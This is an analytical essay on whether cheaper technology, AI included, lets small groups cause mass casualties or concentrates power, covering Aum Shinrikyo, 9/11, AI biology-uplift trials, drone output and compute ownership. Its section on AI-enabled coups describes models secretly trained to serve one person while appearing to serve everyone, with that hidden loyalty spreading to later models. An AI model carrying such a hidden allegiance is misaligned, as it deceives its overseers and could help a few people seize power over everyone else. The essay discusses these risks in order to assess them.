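On this pattern, attacks that kill at least 1,000 people are about 25 times rarer than attacks that kill at least 100. The larger attacks are no rarer than the frequency of smaller ones would suggest. The formula doesn't explain why the pattern exists, and there are too few attacks at the top of the range to be sure it holds there.

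The worst attacks have mostly involved ordinary weapons. In June 2014 Islamic State gunmen murdered more than a thousand captured military recruits near Tikrit in Iraq, and most of the victims of the Hamas-led attack of October 2023 were also shot. Large organisations carried out those attacks, but much smaller groups have killed more than a hundred people in a single attack. A bomb on an Air India flight killed 329 people in 1985, and a truck bomb in Oklahoma City killed 168 in 1995. Small groups have therefore been able to kill on that scale for at least forty years, but very few have done so.

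### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best historical test of what a private organisation can do with money, scientists and a wish to kill huge numbers of people. Shoko Asahara founded it in 1984 as a yoga school. In 1989 it gained legal status as a religion, which brought tax advantages and made the police wary of investigating it. By the mid-1990s it had about 10,000 members in Japan and claimed to have more in Russia. Members who joined its communes handed over their property, and the cult also ran businesses, including computer shops. Estimates of its wealth range from a few hundred million dollars to a billion. It recruited science graduates from good universities and gave some of them laboratories.

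Asahara preached that a world war was coming and that his followers would survive it. In 1990 he and 24 of them ran for parliament, and all lost. The cult had already murdered a lawyer who opposed it, along with his wife and baby son. After the election it began trying to get weapons that could kill huge numbers of people. None of its several attempts at biological weapons is known to have killed anyone, and, as Righetti notes, it gave up on them and made nerve gas instead. It bought a sheep station in Western Australia and looked for uranium there, but never came close to a nuclear weapon. It also planned to manufacture a thousand assault rifles, but had reportedly finished only one by the start of 1995.

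The nerve gas did work. In June 1994 the cult released it in Matsumoto, where judges were hearing a case against the cult, and killed eight people. In March 1995, with a police raid approaching, Asahara's followers hurriedly prepared an attack on the Tokyo subway. The attack killed 14 people, including one who died of her injuries 25 years later, and more than 5,000 sought treatment. The police arrested Asahara within two months, and Japan executed him and 12 followers in 2018.

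Aum's two gas attacks killed 22 people, about a fiftieth of the threshold for mass harm. A shortage of money can't explain why the toll wasn't higher, since Aum had far more than almost any small group could raise. Cheaper equipment would therefore probably have made little difference. Its scientists had degrees but lacked experience in the work Asahara gave them. They also worked in secret, cut off from colleagues who might have spotted their mistakes, and Asahara kept starting new projects.

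Aum's failure gives less reason for confidence in policing. The cult killed people in 1989 and 1994, and was still free to attack the subway in 1995. With another year and a less hurried plan, it might have killed many more, so the death toll reflects the timing of the police raid as much as the limits of what the cult could do.

### September 2001

On 11 September 2001, 19 al-Qaeda hijackers killed 2,977 people, more than 200 times as many as the subway attack. The 9/11 Commission estimated that the plot cost $400,000 to $500,000, or less than $170 for each person killed. The hijackers carried small blades. The plot cost so little because its destructive power came from airliners and skyscrapers that other people had paid for.

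Al-Qaeda was not strictly a small group, because the Taliban government let it run training camps in Afghanistan. Its September 11 hijackings also relied on surprise. Passengers on the fourth plane heard about the other hijackings by telephone and fought back that morning, and airlines soon strengthened their cockpit doors. Nobody has managed anything similar since. Simple weapons can kill thousands when an attacker exploits an overlooked weakness, but defenders may then fix it.

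Al-Qaeda wanted nuclear and biological weapons too. It killed far more people than Aum partly because it didn't wait for them.

### Five explanations and what they predict

Researchers have several explanations for why mass killing is rare. All of them fit the past reasonably well, but they predict different outcomes if tools get cheaper.

| Explanation | Prediction if tools get cheaper |
|---|---|
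| Few people want mass death | Few extra attempts, though each may kill more people |
| Capable people have more to lose | Little change while the tools need skill, then a sharp rise once unskilled people can use them |
| Police catch plots that have many members | Little change unless the tools replace accomplices |
| Tacit knowledge is scarce | More attempts, most of which fail |
| Simpler weapons serve the purpose | Groups adopt new tools for convenience, with few extra deaths |

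Most armed groups want something that mass killing would put at risk, such as territory, recruits or a political settlement. But *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* attributes the rarity of bioterrorism mainly to technological limits, and argues that many people and groups would want to cause a catastrophe if they had the means. Aum belonged to what Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual. Nobody has a good way to count the others, because people who want to kill thousands and see no way to do it rarely say so.

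There is some direct evidence that people with the skills to cause mass harm refrain from doing so. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* reports on discussions with Swiss life scientists from more than 30 institutes. Only one had been involved in a case of suspected deliberate misuse, and most thought the risk very low compared with other criminal or terrorist threats. They pointed out that although the tools had been available for years, there had been only one large incident, the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher for the US Army, had sent the letters.

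This record is weaker evidence of restraint than it seems. Righetti estimates that about 33,000 trained biologists could recreate a dangerous virus. If that many had been able to do so for 20 years, and one in a million were willing in any given year, the expected number of attempts would be about 0.7. If one in ten million were willing, it would be 0.07. An absence of attempts would be unsurprising at either rate, so we can't tell from the record whether skilled biologists are more restrained than other people or there are too few of them for us to expect an attempt.

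The explanation based on detection is easier to quantify. Suppose each member of a plot has a 2 per cent chance of giving it away before the attack. A plot with three members then has a 94 per cent chance of staying secret, one with 50 members a 36 per cent chance, and one with 200 less than a 2 per cent chance. Aum and al-Qaeda both kept large plots going, but they may be exceptions that we know about because they succeeded. On this view, a robot or computer program that does an accomplice's job is more dangerous than a 90 per cent cut in the price of parts.

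Aum's failures with biological weapons fit the explanation based on tacit knowledge, and so does the history of amateur biology. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* calls it a "myth" that the growth of do-it-yourself biology would equip terrorists. It quotes two early warnings, a 2003 article's claim that home molecular laboratories were "not far off" and a 2008 article's scenario of practically anyone of average intelligence creating new organisms in a garage. Amateur laboratories did appear, but no mass-casualty attack has come from one.

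The last explanation has the most support from printed guns and drones, which both spread quickly for reasons other than killing power. Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, also fits. He was exceptionally able and evaded the FBI for almost 20 years, yet he used homemade bombs and killed three people. If this explanation is right, making simple weapons harder to get would make other weapons relatively more attractive, so governments should watch for groups switching to them.

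These explanations can all be partly true, and how much each one matters depends on how many steps an attacker has to get right. Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson model biological attacks in *Who Should We Fear More*. In their model, when an attack takes many steps, the culprit is probably a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely culprits.

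If one strong organisation has a 90 per cent chance of completing each step of an attack, and a thousand weak groups have a 50 per cent chance each, the strong organisation is over a hundred times more likely than all the weak groups combined to carry out a successful 20-step attack. With five steps, the weak groups together can expect about 31 successes and the strong organisation 0.6. A tool that removes 15 of the 20 steps would therefore make the weak groups the main source of successful attacks, while cheaper tools that leave every step in place make little difference to who is dangerous.

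### Amodei's argument

*The Adolescence of Technology* addresses the third row of the table in the four-number model, where people willing to kill catch up in ability. Amodei thinks that ability and motive may be negatively correlated. Somebody able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. A disturbed loner may want to kill as many people as possible but lacks the skill and patience. Amodei fears that AI will give the loner the expert's ability without the restraint that used to come with it. The AI would guide him through the process over weeks or months and help whenever something went wrong, much as technical support helps a customer fix a computer.

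Amodei's argument holds if the correlation exists, but the evidence for it is thin. He names Kaczynski, Ivins and Aum as rare exceptions, and there are too few cases to say how rare they should have been. Skill and extremism also go together in some settings. The sociologist Diego Gambetta and the political scientist Steffen Hertog found that engineers are heavily over-represented among violent Islamists from Muslim countries. Righetti assumes that a biologist who could make a virus is ten times more likely to try in a given year than a science graduate who could. This assumption is about choosing a virus as the weapon, while Amodei is writing about the wish to kill at all, so it doesn't directly contradict him. But it implies that a large share of the danger may already come from experts, in which case helping novices would raise the total by less.

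Amodei thinks the best objection to his own argument is that the people AI would help most may not use it. Few disturbed people have the patience for an attack that takes months. A disease might infect the attacker, is hard to aim at chosen victims, and doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people. He thinks an attack probably wouldn't happen as soon as it became widely possible. But he considers this flimsy protection when millions of people have access for years, since one attack would be enough to cause mass harm.

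Few would-be attackers seem to persist with long projects. From past plots and a survey of forecasters, Righetti estimates that of those who put in a month of effort, about a third would continue for three months, 8 per cent for a year and 4 per cent for two years. This lowers the risk from slow projects, but AI could weaken that protection by saving time. If it cut a year's work to six months, the share who persisted long enough would double from 8 to 16 per cent, even if nobody became more determined.

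Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, both quoted in Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, welcome AI companies' work on pandemics. But they say the field as a whole is "overly focused" on the lone virus terrorist, which leaves the threats from states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". Aum's history supports their view, because a rich group that has some trained members and lacks one skill needs much less help than a loner who lacks everything.

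### Does AI help novices?

Amodei wrote that his company's measurements in mid-2025 suggested AI might already be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in some relevant areas. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, were more cautious. They found that AI systems matched or beat experts on many tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94 per cent of specialists at troubleshooting laboratory procedures. But they called the evidence of real-world help "mixed". One company's study had found substantial help with harmless stand-in tasks, while earlier studies had found little or none. Most of these studies were small and soon out of date. Some experts also told them that equipment, controlled materials and difficult procedures would still stop most novices.

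Their report came out just before the results of the largest laboratory trial so far. One of the trial's organisers explains in METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) that AI had begun to beat experts on tests, but nobody knew whether it could help a novice do physical work they couldn't otherwise do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the best large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) of mid-2025, with the safety filters off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that stand in for producing a virus.

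Four of the people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of those without it (6.6 per cent), a difference too small to be meaningful. Forecasters had expected 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without. The AI group got further on average, was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and finished one of the easier tasks about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

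The trial had so few successes that it had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so it can't rule out a useful effect. But its results make a very large effect from those models unlikely. In the first row of the model's table, the trial's central estimate would shorten the average wait between attacks from 125 years to about 88, and the top of its range would shorten it to about 48. A hundredfold rise would shorten it to 15 months.

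AI has improved novices' performance far more on computer-based biology tasks than in the laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to LLMs raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, which seems to be an odds ratio, since the percentages rose about three and a half times.

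*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon, is the broadest study of planning. In it, 527 non-experts wrote attack plans involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material, and experts graded the plans without knowing which writers had used AI. An unreleased model gave what the experts considered expert-level instruction in all four areas, but it improved the plans enough to exceed the study's threshold only in the radiological one. After the company added safeguards, the model no longer exceeded the threshold there either. The nuclear scenario was about smuggling material, not building a bomb, and the other scenarios aimed at 100 or more casualties, far below a thousand deaths. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the grades are only the experts' guesses about what would have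 worked.

Later evidence has not settled the matter. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes a small trial that compared how much two AI models helped novices plan the reconstruction of a virus. The result was not statistically significant, and the trial involved no laboratory work, though the company has begun laboratory trials for more capable models. Models have improved enormously since mid-2025. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, cites work showing that current models can accurately guide a user through producing a live virus. Claims that AI lacks the knowledge are therefore out of date, but this work doesn't show how many novices could follow the guidance.

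### From knowledge to physical production

The gap between the computer and the laboratory has several likely causes. Hong and colleagues point out that experts usually write the test questions, in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer. The AI models their participants used often gave incorrect genetic sequences and materials. People who used AI more did no better on the one task where the researchers could check this. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because some skills are easier to learn by watching. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a pilot with untrained staff at Los Alamos, counts AI as giving "real uplift" only when it improves what a person can do in practice.

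Better models should close part of this gap. They make fewer mistakes and can increasingly identify errors in an experiment from a picture of it. But the trial also made the work easier than it would be for an attacker, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and materials and could practise openly. A secret group would have to obtain the equipment and materials itself and work without being noticed.

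People with some training may gain the most from AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with basic university biology can ask more precise questions and judge the answers better. There seem to be no published laboratory trials that measure this, although such a trial would be more relevant to a group like Aum than another trial of complete beginners.

Even a large rise in ability might not bring an equal rise in attacks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what they would conclude if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with only a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. This is informed opinion, and forecasters had greatly overestimated the results of the first trial. But it fits the idea that policing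 and a lack of willingness or materials would still hold back many people who gained the ability.

The biological results also apply better to some weapons than to others. In uranium enrichment, AI could explain the engineering to a small group but couldn't supply the uranium or the plant, so the laboratory trial probably overstates how much AI would help. AI could help more with autonomous drones, because much of what a group lacks is software, which is one of the things AI produces best. The group wouldn't need a laboratory to put a working program to use, but it would still need the drones and somewhere to test them.

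## Does technology spread power or concentrate it?

The AI models that might one day help a novice make a weapon come from a few very large companies, which train them in data centres costing billions of dollars. The same technology can therefore make individuals more capable and those companies much more powerful. Some people who say that technology "concentrates power in few hands" mean that a few people can now do the damage that once took an army, while others mean that governments and large companies gain the most from new technology, so their share of power grows.

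Technology can concentrate power and still let small groups cause mass harm, because concentration depends on how the strong compare with the weak, not on how much harm a given number of people can do. In an invented example, the most people a small group can kill in one attack rises from 20 to 2,000, while the most a government can kill rises from 100,000 to 100 million. The government goes from 5,000 times as destructive as the group to 50,000 times, so power is more concentrated even though the group can now kill 100 times as many people.

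So evidence for one claim isn't evidence against the other. Small groups could gain the power to cause mass harm even though the United States spends heavily on defence, and cheap quadcopters don't show that states are losing power.

### Orwell's rule

Ten weeks after Hiroshima, George Orwell complained in *You and the Atom Bomb* (1945) that newspapers had printed plenty of diagrams of protons and neutrons but had said little about how hard the bomb was to make. While the bomb was still a rumour, many people had believed that once physicists split the atom, almost anybody could have the weapon, including "some lonely lunatic in a laboratory". President Truman's remarks suggested instead that the bomb was extremely expensive and that only three or four countries could make it.

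Orwell thought this mattered because, with some exceptions, ages in which the dominant weapon is expensive or difficult to make tend towards despotism. When it is cheap and simple, he wrote, "the common people have a chance". He called tanks, battleships and bombers inherently tyrannical, and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades inherently democratic. But he thought a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it".

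Guns were his main evidence. People could make muskets almost anywhere, which he thought had made the American and French revolutions possible. Rifles were more complex, but scores of countries could produce them and smugglers could move them, so Boers, Moroccans and Abyssinians could fight for their independence, "sometimes with success". The Abyssinians (Ethiopians) beat an Italian army at Adwa in 1896, largely with imported rifles. But they had an emperor and around 100,000 troops, and in the same decades European armies with rifles and machine guns conquered most of the rest of Africa. Cheap guns seem to have helped whoever could organise the most people, which was sometimes a rebellion but often a state.

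As Orwell expected, the atomic bomb stayed expensive, few countries built it, and those that did have not used it on one another. But he also expected it to rob "the exploited classes and peoples of all power to revolt", and he was badly wrong. Most European colonies became independent over the next thirty years. Algeria won independence from France in 1962 after a long guerrilla war, two years after France tested its first bomb. The bomb was far too destructive to use against a rebellion on territory the government wanted to keep, so rifles and mines mattered more. The most powerful weapon of an age doesn't necessarily determine who rules. Its cost doesn't determine how a country is governed either, since Britain and France built the bomb and remained democracies.

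Drones fit both parts of Orwell's rule, since they first concentrated power and later spread it. Matthew Petti writes in Reason that the first military drones reinforced power from the top down, because only someone with the resources for mass surveillance had much use for them. Israel used drones to help destroy Syrian air defences in Lebanon in 1982, and then to watch rebels in the south of the country for two decades. The CIA used one to kill an al-Qaeda member in Yemen in 2002. Militias in Lebanon and Yemen now fly cheap attack drones, which Petti calls "a poor man's air force".

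FPV drones also don't fit Orwell's assumption that cheap weapons are simple. A musket was cheap because it was simple, so rebels who couldn't buy muskets could have them made locally. Drones are cheap because enormous factories mass-produce their chips, motors and cameras. Rebels can afford the drones but can't make most of the parts, so they depend on industries that other people own. The few drones they can buy may also be of little use against an opponent who can buy a million.

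### The advantages of size

Large producers can spread their fixed costs over more units. Suppose that designing a drone and equipping a factory costs $10 million, and that each drone then costs $300 in parts and labour. A company that makes a million drones spends $310 on each, while a workshop that paid the same set-up costs and made only a thousand would spend $10,300 on each. In practice the workshop would copy an existing design and do without most of the equipment, but it would then have to accept whatever parts are on sale. Large producers also benefit more from Wright's law, which says that the cost of each unit falls as a producer's total output grows.

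The war in Ukraine shows how much states can make once they decide to.

| Country | Kind of drone | Output or plan |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | All kinds | 10 million a year, with a target of 20 million |
| Ukraine | FPV | 8 to 9 million in 2026 |
| Ukraine | Long-range | About 300 a day, with a plan for 1,000 |
| Russia | FPV, by Russia's account | Capacity of more than 15,000 a day |
| Russia | FPV, by Ukraine's account | 7.3 million planned for 2026 |
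| Russia | Drones meant to exhaust air defences | 10,000 a month |

Ukraine's overall figure comes from President Zelensky, reported in Struck-Feshchenko's *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (2026). The FPV and long-range figures come from RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* and Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). The Russian figures come from Denis Manturov, a deputy prime minister quoted by the state news agency TASS, and from Ukraine's top commander, cited by The Moscow Times (2026). The last row is a Ukrainian military intelligence estimate from NV's *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes* (2026).

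All of these people had reasons to exaggerate. Zelensky wanted foreign help to double production, and Manturov was describing what Russian companies could supply, which may be more than they actually supply. But 15,000 a day is about 5.5 million a year, so the two sides' figures for Russian FPV drones aren't far apart. Exaggeration is also unlikely to account for all of the growth. Manturov says Russian companies can now make as many FPV drones in a day as they made in a month in 2023, a thirtyfold increase.

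At Ukraine's claimed rate, 1,000 drones is less than an hour's production. Ten million drones at $500 each would cost $5 billion, so having enough to change a war is expensive even though each drone is cheap. RBC-Ukraine reports that the number of drones has changed how Russia attacks, which it used to do in groups of 30 to 50 people. An independent armed group might need months to collect as many drones as either army uses in a morning. In a long war, a cheap weapon seems to favour whoever can produce the most, which is close to the opposite of what Orwell expected.

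### Chokepoints

Both armies in turn depend on China. A Ukrainian intelligence official, quoted in the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Force Generation and Technological Adaptations Update June 11, 2025*, said that Russia had a "critical dependency" on Chinese parts for both short-range and long-range drones. The parts he listed make up most of a drone, and included engines, processors, optics, navigation systems and control boards. He gave no percentage, and China's exact share of the parts trade is hard to establish, partly because, by his account, its manufacturers change their names and use shell companies to get round sanctions. China also doesn't publish its output of military drones. DJI's 70 per cent share of the world market gives some idea of China's importance, but that figure is for finished drones from one company.

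A stage of production that only one or a few suppliers can carry out is called a chokepoint, and it gives them power over everyone further along the chain. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures how severe the chokepoints are in the supply chain for AI, some of which matter for drones too. He uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the standard measure of how concentrated a market is:

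index = the sum of each supplier's percentage share, squared

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares. Four suppliers with 25 per cent each give 4 × 25², or 2,500. A supplier with 90 per cent of the market contributes 8,100 by itself, and a monopoly gives 10,000. American regulators call a market highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800.

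| Market | Index |
|---|---|
| Use of leading AI models | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory chips | 4,174 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 |
| Rare-earth processing | 8,100 |
| Gallium production | about 9,800 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 10,000 |

The companies that the public knows best are in the least concentrated markets. Concentration is most extreme in materials and machinery, where one firm or one country dominates. Rare earths, for example, go into the magnets of small electric motors, including those in most drones. Akimitsu argues that people created these chokepoints, since refining is much more concentrated than the mineral deposits are. He also explains why losing the supply of such an input is a greater concern than its price. The input is only a small share of the finished product's cost, but production can stop altogether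 without it.

Chokepoints can concentrate power among states, but they barely reduce the danger from small groups. An army that needs millions of motors has to rely on a few large suppliers, and the government that regulates those suppliers can threaten to cut off its supply. Somebody who wants a thousand motors can buy them from hobby shops. If sanctions haven't stopped Russia from getting Chinese parts by the million, an export ban is unlikely to stop a group that needs one ten-thousandth as many. Chokepoints are more useful against small groups when the material has no ordinary buyers, as with highly enriched uranium.

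### Who owns the computing power

Computing power for AI is the clearest current case of large organisations increasing their lead over smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The data doesn't capture every owner, so the true share may be somewhat lower.

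How concentrated this is depends on whether we count companies or countries. Five companies that split 71 per cent equally would contribute only about 1,000 points to the index, well under the regulators' threshold. But all five are American. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) adds up companies' public plans for AI data centres. By 2030 these would draw 48.5 gigawatts, including 35.3 in the United States and 2.5 in China. Measured by country, the American share alone contributes about 5,300 points. The gap with China may be smaller, because the figures leave out unannounced plans. Still, a government that could command the companies on its soil would control far more than any one company does.

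The use of AI computing power is also less concentrated than its ownership. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers of advanced AI together use less than half of the world's total. Two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, rent nearly all of what they use from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). But the leaders are growing fast. OpenAI's computing power rose about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, and no small group could match even a tiny fraction of that.

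### Ruling without soldiers

Even with factories and computers, a ruler has always needed soldiers who will shoot and officials who will carry out orders, and any of them can refuse. In August 1991 hardliners in the Soviet government sent tanks into Moscow, but elite troops wouldn't storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) discusses the work of the political scientist Milan Svolik, who explains why rulers both need their armed forces and fear them.

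Surveillance has traditionally needed many people too. In 1989 the East German secret police had roughly 90,000 staff and 180,000 informants for a population of about 16 million, or one staff member or informant for every 60 people, and they still failed to save the regime. Software that reads messages and recognises faces can do much of this work, and it costs little more to write for a hundred million people than for one million. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* cites research finding that digital surveillance and control of information help governments suppress their opponents.

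Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, take this much further in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They argue that sufficiently advanced AI could replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a coup has always required. A head of state might have military robots built to obey him personally, even when his orders are illegal. Someone inside an AI company might secretly train its models to serve that person while appearing to serve everyone. Because AI increasingly helps to build new AI, the secret loyalty could spread to later models. Or a few people might have exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons, and use it to seize power before others catch up.

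Nobody has attempted a coup of this kind, and the version with robots is well beyond what robots can do in late 2026. Robots need people to maintain them, and those people can refuse too. A ruler who replaced his soldiers with AI would also depend on whoever supplied and updated it, a problem that *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* raises. Democracies now fail more often because elected leaders gradually extend their own authority than because someone suddenly seizes power, and surveillance and obedient officials may help such leaders more than robot soldiers would.

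The technology isn't ready, but that is not a good reason to dismiss the argument. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power isn't a catastrophe by itself, and that anyone predicting one has to explain why the usual ways of correcting abuses would fail. Davidson and his co-authors explain how one of them could. Automation could remove ordinary people's power to stop abuses by refusing to cooperate, which is probably the most important correction once courts and elections have failed.

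Rulers have sometimes protected themselves against coups by dividing their forces, so that the army and a palace guard can each stop the other. Automation could undo that protection if both forces ran on AI from one supplier, because whoever controlled the supplier could switch off both.

The full title of the Forethought paper refers to "a small group" seizing power, which combines the two meanings of concentration. The group has few members, but unlike a terrorist cell, it starts out in charge of a government, an army or a giant company. It could do far more harm than a terrorist cell because capturing a state would give it the resources a cell lacks.

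### What a lead doesn't protect against

The case that technology favours the strong is good, particularly for drones and AI, but weak groups can still do serious harm. Al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States in 2001, although the United States was vastly stronger. Superior strength protects a country mostly by deterring attackers who have something to lose, so it works less well against small groups, which have very little to lose.

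Destroying a place is also much easier than governing it, as Deudney noted in contrasting destruction with conquest. Military planners often use a rule of thumb of 20 soldiers or police per thousand residents to keep order in a hostile area. By that rule, controlling a city of a million takes 20,000 people, about a hundred times as many as the largest group counted as small. The 11 September attacks took 19 hijackers. A technology can therefore help small groups kill without helping them gain power. If AI did replace soldiers, controlling a city would take fewer people, but mainly for those who could afford the machines.

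What only the leader can do today soon becomes cheap enough for others to do too. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of falling AI costs. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that the same amount of money buys better performance, so those already ahead can advance further.

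Falling costs have greatly widened access to AI. Training a program to label a standard set of images with 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. In 2020 OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing to train GPT-3, and two years later another company said it could match the model for a tenth of the price.

An example shows both effects at once. Suppose that a dollar buys ten times as much effective computing every three years, and that a dangerous capability needs as much of it as $10 billion buys today. A leading company spends $1 billion on training a model, an ordinary company $10 million and an individual $10,000. The table gives the effective computing each budget buys, measured by what it would cost today, with the first appearance of the capability in bold.

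| Year | Leading company | Ordinary company | Individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $10 million | $10,000 |
| 3 | **$10 billion** | $100 million | $100,000 |
| 9 | $1 trillion | **$10 billion** | $10 million |
| 18 | $1,000 trillion | $10 trillion | **$10 billion** |

The leading company always has 100,000 times as much as the individual. Yet in year 18 the individual gets a capability that nobody had at the start. The leader's advantage determines how long everyone else has to wait, and here the individual waits 15 years.

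Real progress has been faster than in this example. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year, and Pilz and colleagues report that the price of computing power halves roughly every two years. Together, these trends multiply what a dollar of computing can achieve by about 4.2 each year, or by ten every 19 months. At that rate, the individual would be about eight years behind the leader.

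Leaders have also been spending more each year, which widens their lead. If the leading company in the table spent $10 billion instead of $1 billion, it would have the capability at once, but the individual would still get it in year 18. Higher spending by the leader therefore brings the danger forward without delaying wide access to the capability, though the longer gap between the two leaves more time to prepare.

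The value of that time depends on whether the leader can use its better technology for defence. Pilz and colleagues think it often can. For example, a company with the best model could find and repair weaknesses in software before attackers with weaker models could exploit them. But they doubt this will always work, because even an excellent model of proteins might not yield a cure for a toxic agent that somebody designed with a worse one. They also describe performance ceilings, beyond which further improvement has little practical value, so followers catch up. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, and nobody gains much from having the best one. Weapons may have a similar ceiling, since one that can kill everyone in a crowded building is no less deadly when a rival has a better one.

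The model is about training AI and applies only partly to physical weapons. In the model, anyone with the money can buy what they need. That is true of drones and mostly true of computing power, but not of enriched uranium, which a seller can refuse to supply at any price.

### How each danger feeds the other

Orwell ended his essay by imagining a bomb as cheap and easy to make as "a bicycle or an alarm clock". He thought it might have plunged the world back into barbarism, or else have ended national sovereignty and the centralised police state. Bostrom's "easy nukes" story starts from nearly the same idea and can also end in collapse, but in its other ending the police state becomes stronger than ever because frightened people accept it. The two writers disagree about whether governments would lose control before they could tighten it.

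History since 2001 gives Bostrom's version some support, at least for attacks that a state can survive. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance powers, 45 days after the September 11 attacks. The government later relied on it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. In 2014 a federal privacy board reported that it had found no case in which this programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation into a threat to the country. Fear of a few people had led to a lasting increase in state power with little visible benefit. A leader could also use the same records to suppress the opposition, whatever the reason for collecting them.

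The influence also runs the other way, since states tend to lose control of some of the weapons they produce in bulk. When Albania's government lost control of much of the country in 1997, crowds looted the army's depots and took more than half a million weapons, some of which reached rebels in neighbouring Kosovo. If one in 10,000 of the drones that Ukraine makes in a year went missing, that would be 1,000 drones, many more than independent groups have used in any attack so far. Old drones are less useful than old rifles, because batteries wear out and armies learn to jam particular models. But most cities have no jammers, so a drone that is obsolete at the front could still be dangerous there. Pilots and engineers trained in a war also take their skills home afterwards.

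With AI, protecting against one danger can increase the other. If many people have the most capable models, nobody can use exclusive access to stage a coup. But when a company publishes a model's parameters, anybody with suitable hardware can run it, so the individual in the table doesn't have to wait eight years. If only a few companies hold the models, the individual still has to wait, but those companies, or a government that takes them over, have the exclusive access that Davidson and his co-authors fear. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* concludes that neither arrangement is "automatically safe", and that much depends on who can hold the people in control to account.

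## What could reduce the danger, and at what cost?

Most measures against small groups also restrict people who mean no harm, and some would give governments much more power. The measures are easier to compare by which of the four links each one acts on: cheaper inputs, a cheaper weapon, a willing attacker who obtains it, or a defence that fails.

Taxing electricity would be a very expensive way to reduce the danger. The world uses roughly 30 trillion kilowatt-hours a year, so a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour would cost users about $300 billion annually. But it would add at most $8,100 to the power bill for enriching a bomb's worth of uranium in centrifuges. Taxing motors and cameras would be nearly as wasteful, since almost everyone who buys them is harmless. Most serious proposals would therefore leave prices alone and instead keep weapons, or their scarcest ingredients, away from people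 who would use them.

### Why controls on nuclear material work

Highly enriched uranium is about as easy to control as a dangerous material could be, because few places make it, hardly any civilians need it, and inspectors can measure how much there is. Power stations run on fuel that can't cause a nuclear explosion, so a government can refuse almost every would-be buyer of highly enriched uranium without harming an industry.

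*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which applies the lessons of nuclear policy to AI, describes how governments control nuclear trade. They coordinate their export rules through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, measure shipments before and after transit, and tell allies about suspicious activity. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors compare plant operators' records with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to check that nobody touches the material between visits.

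The cameras are necessary because measurements are never exact. Suppose a plant processes 10 tonnes of material a year and inspectors can measure it to within 0.3 per cent. That leaves 30 kilograms in doubt, which could be more than enough for a bomb. Uranium stored in sealed containers is much easier to account for, because inspectors can count the containers.

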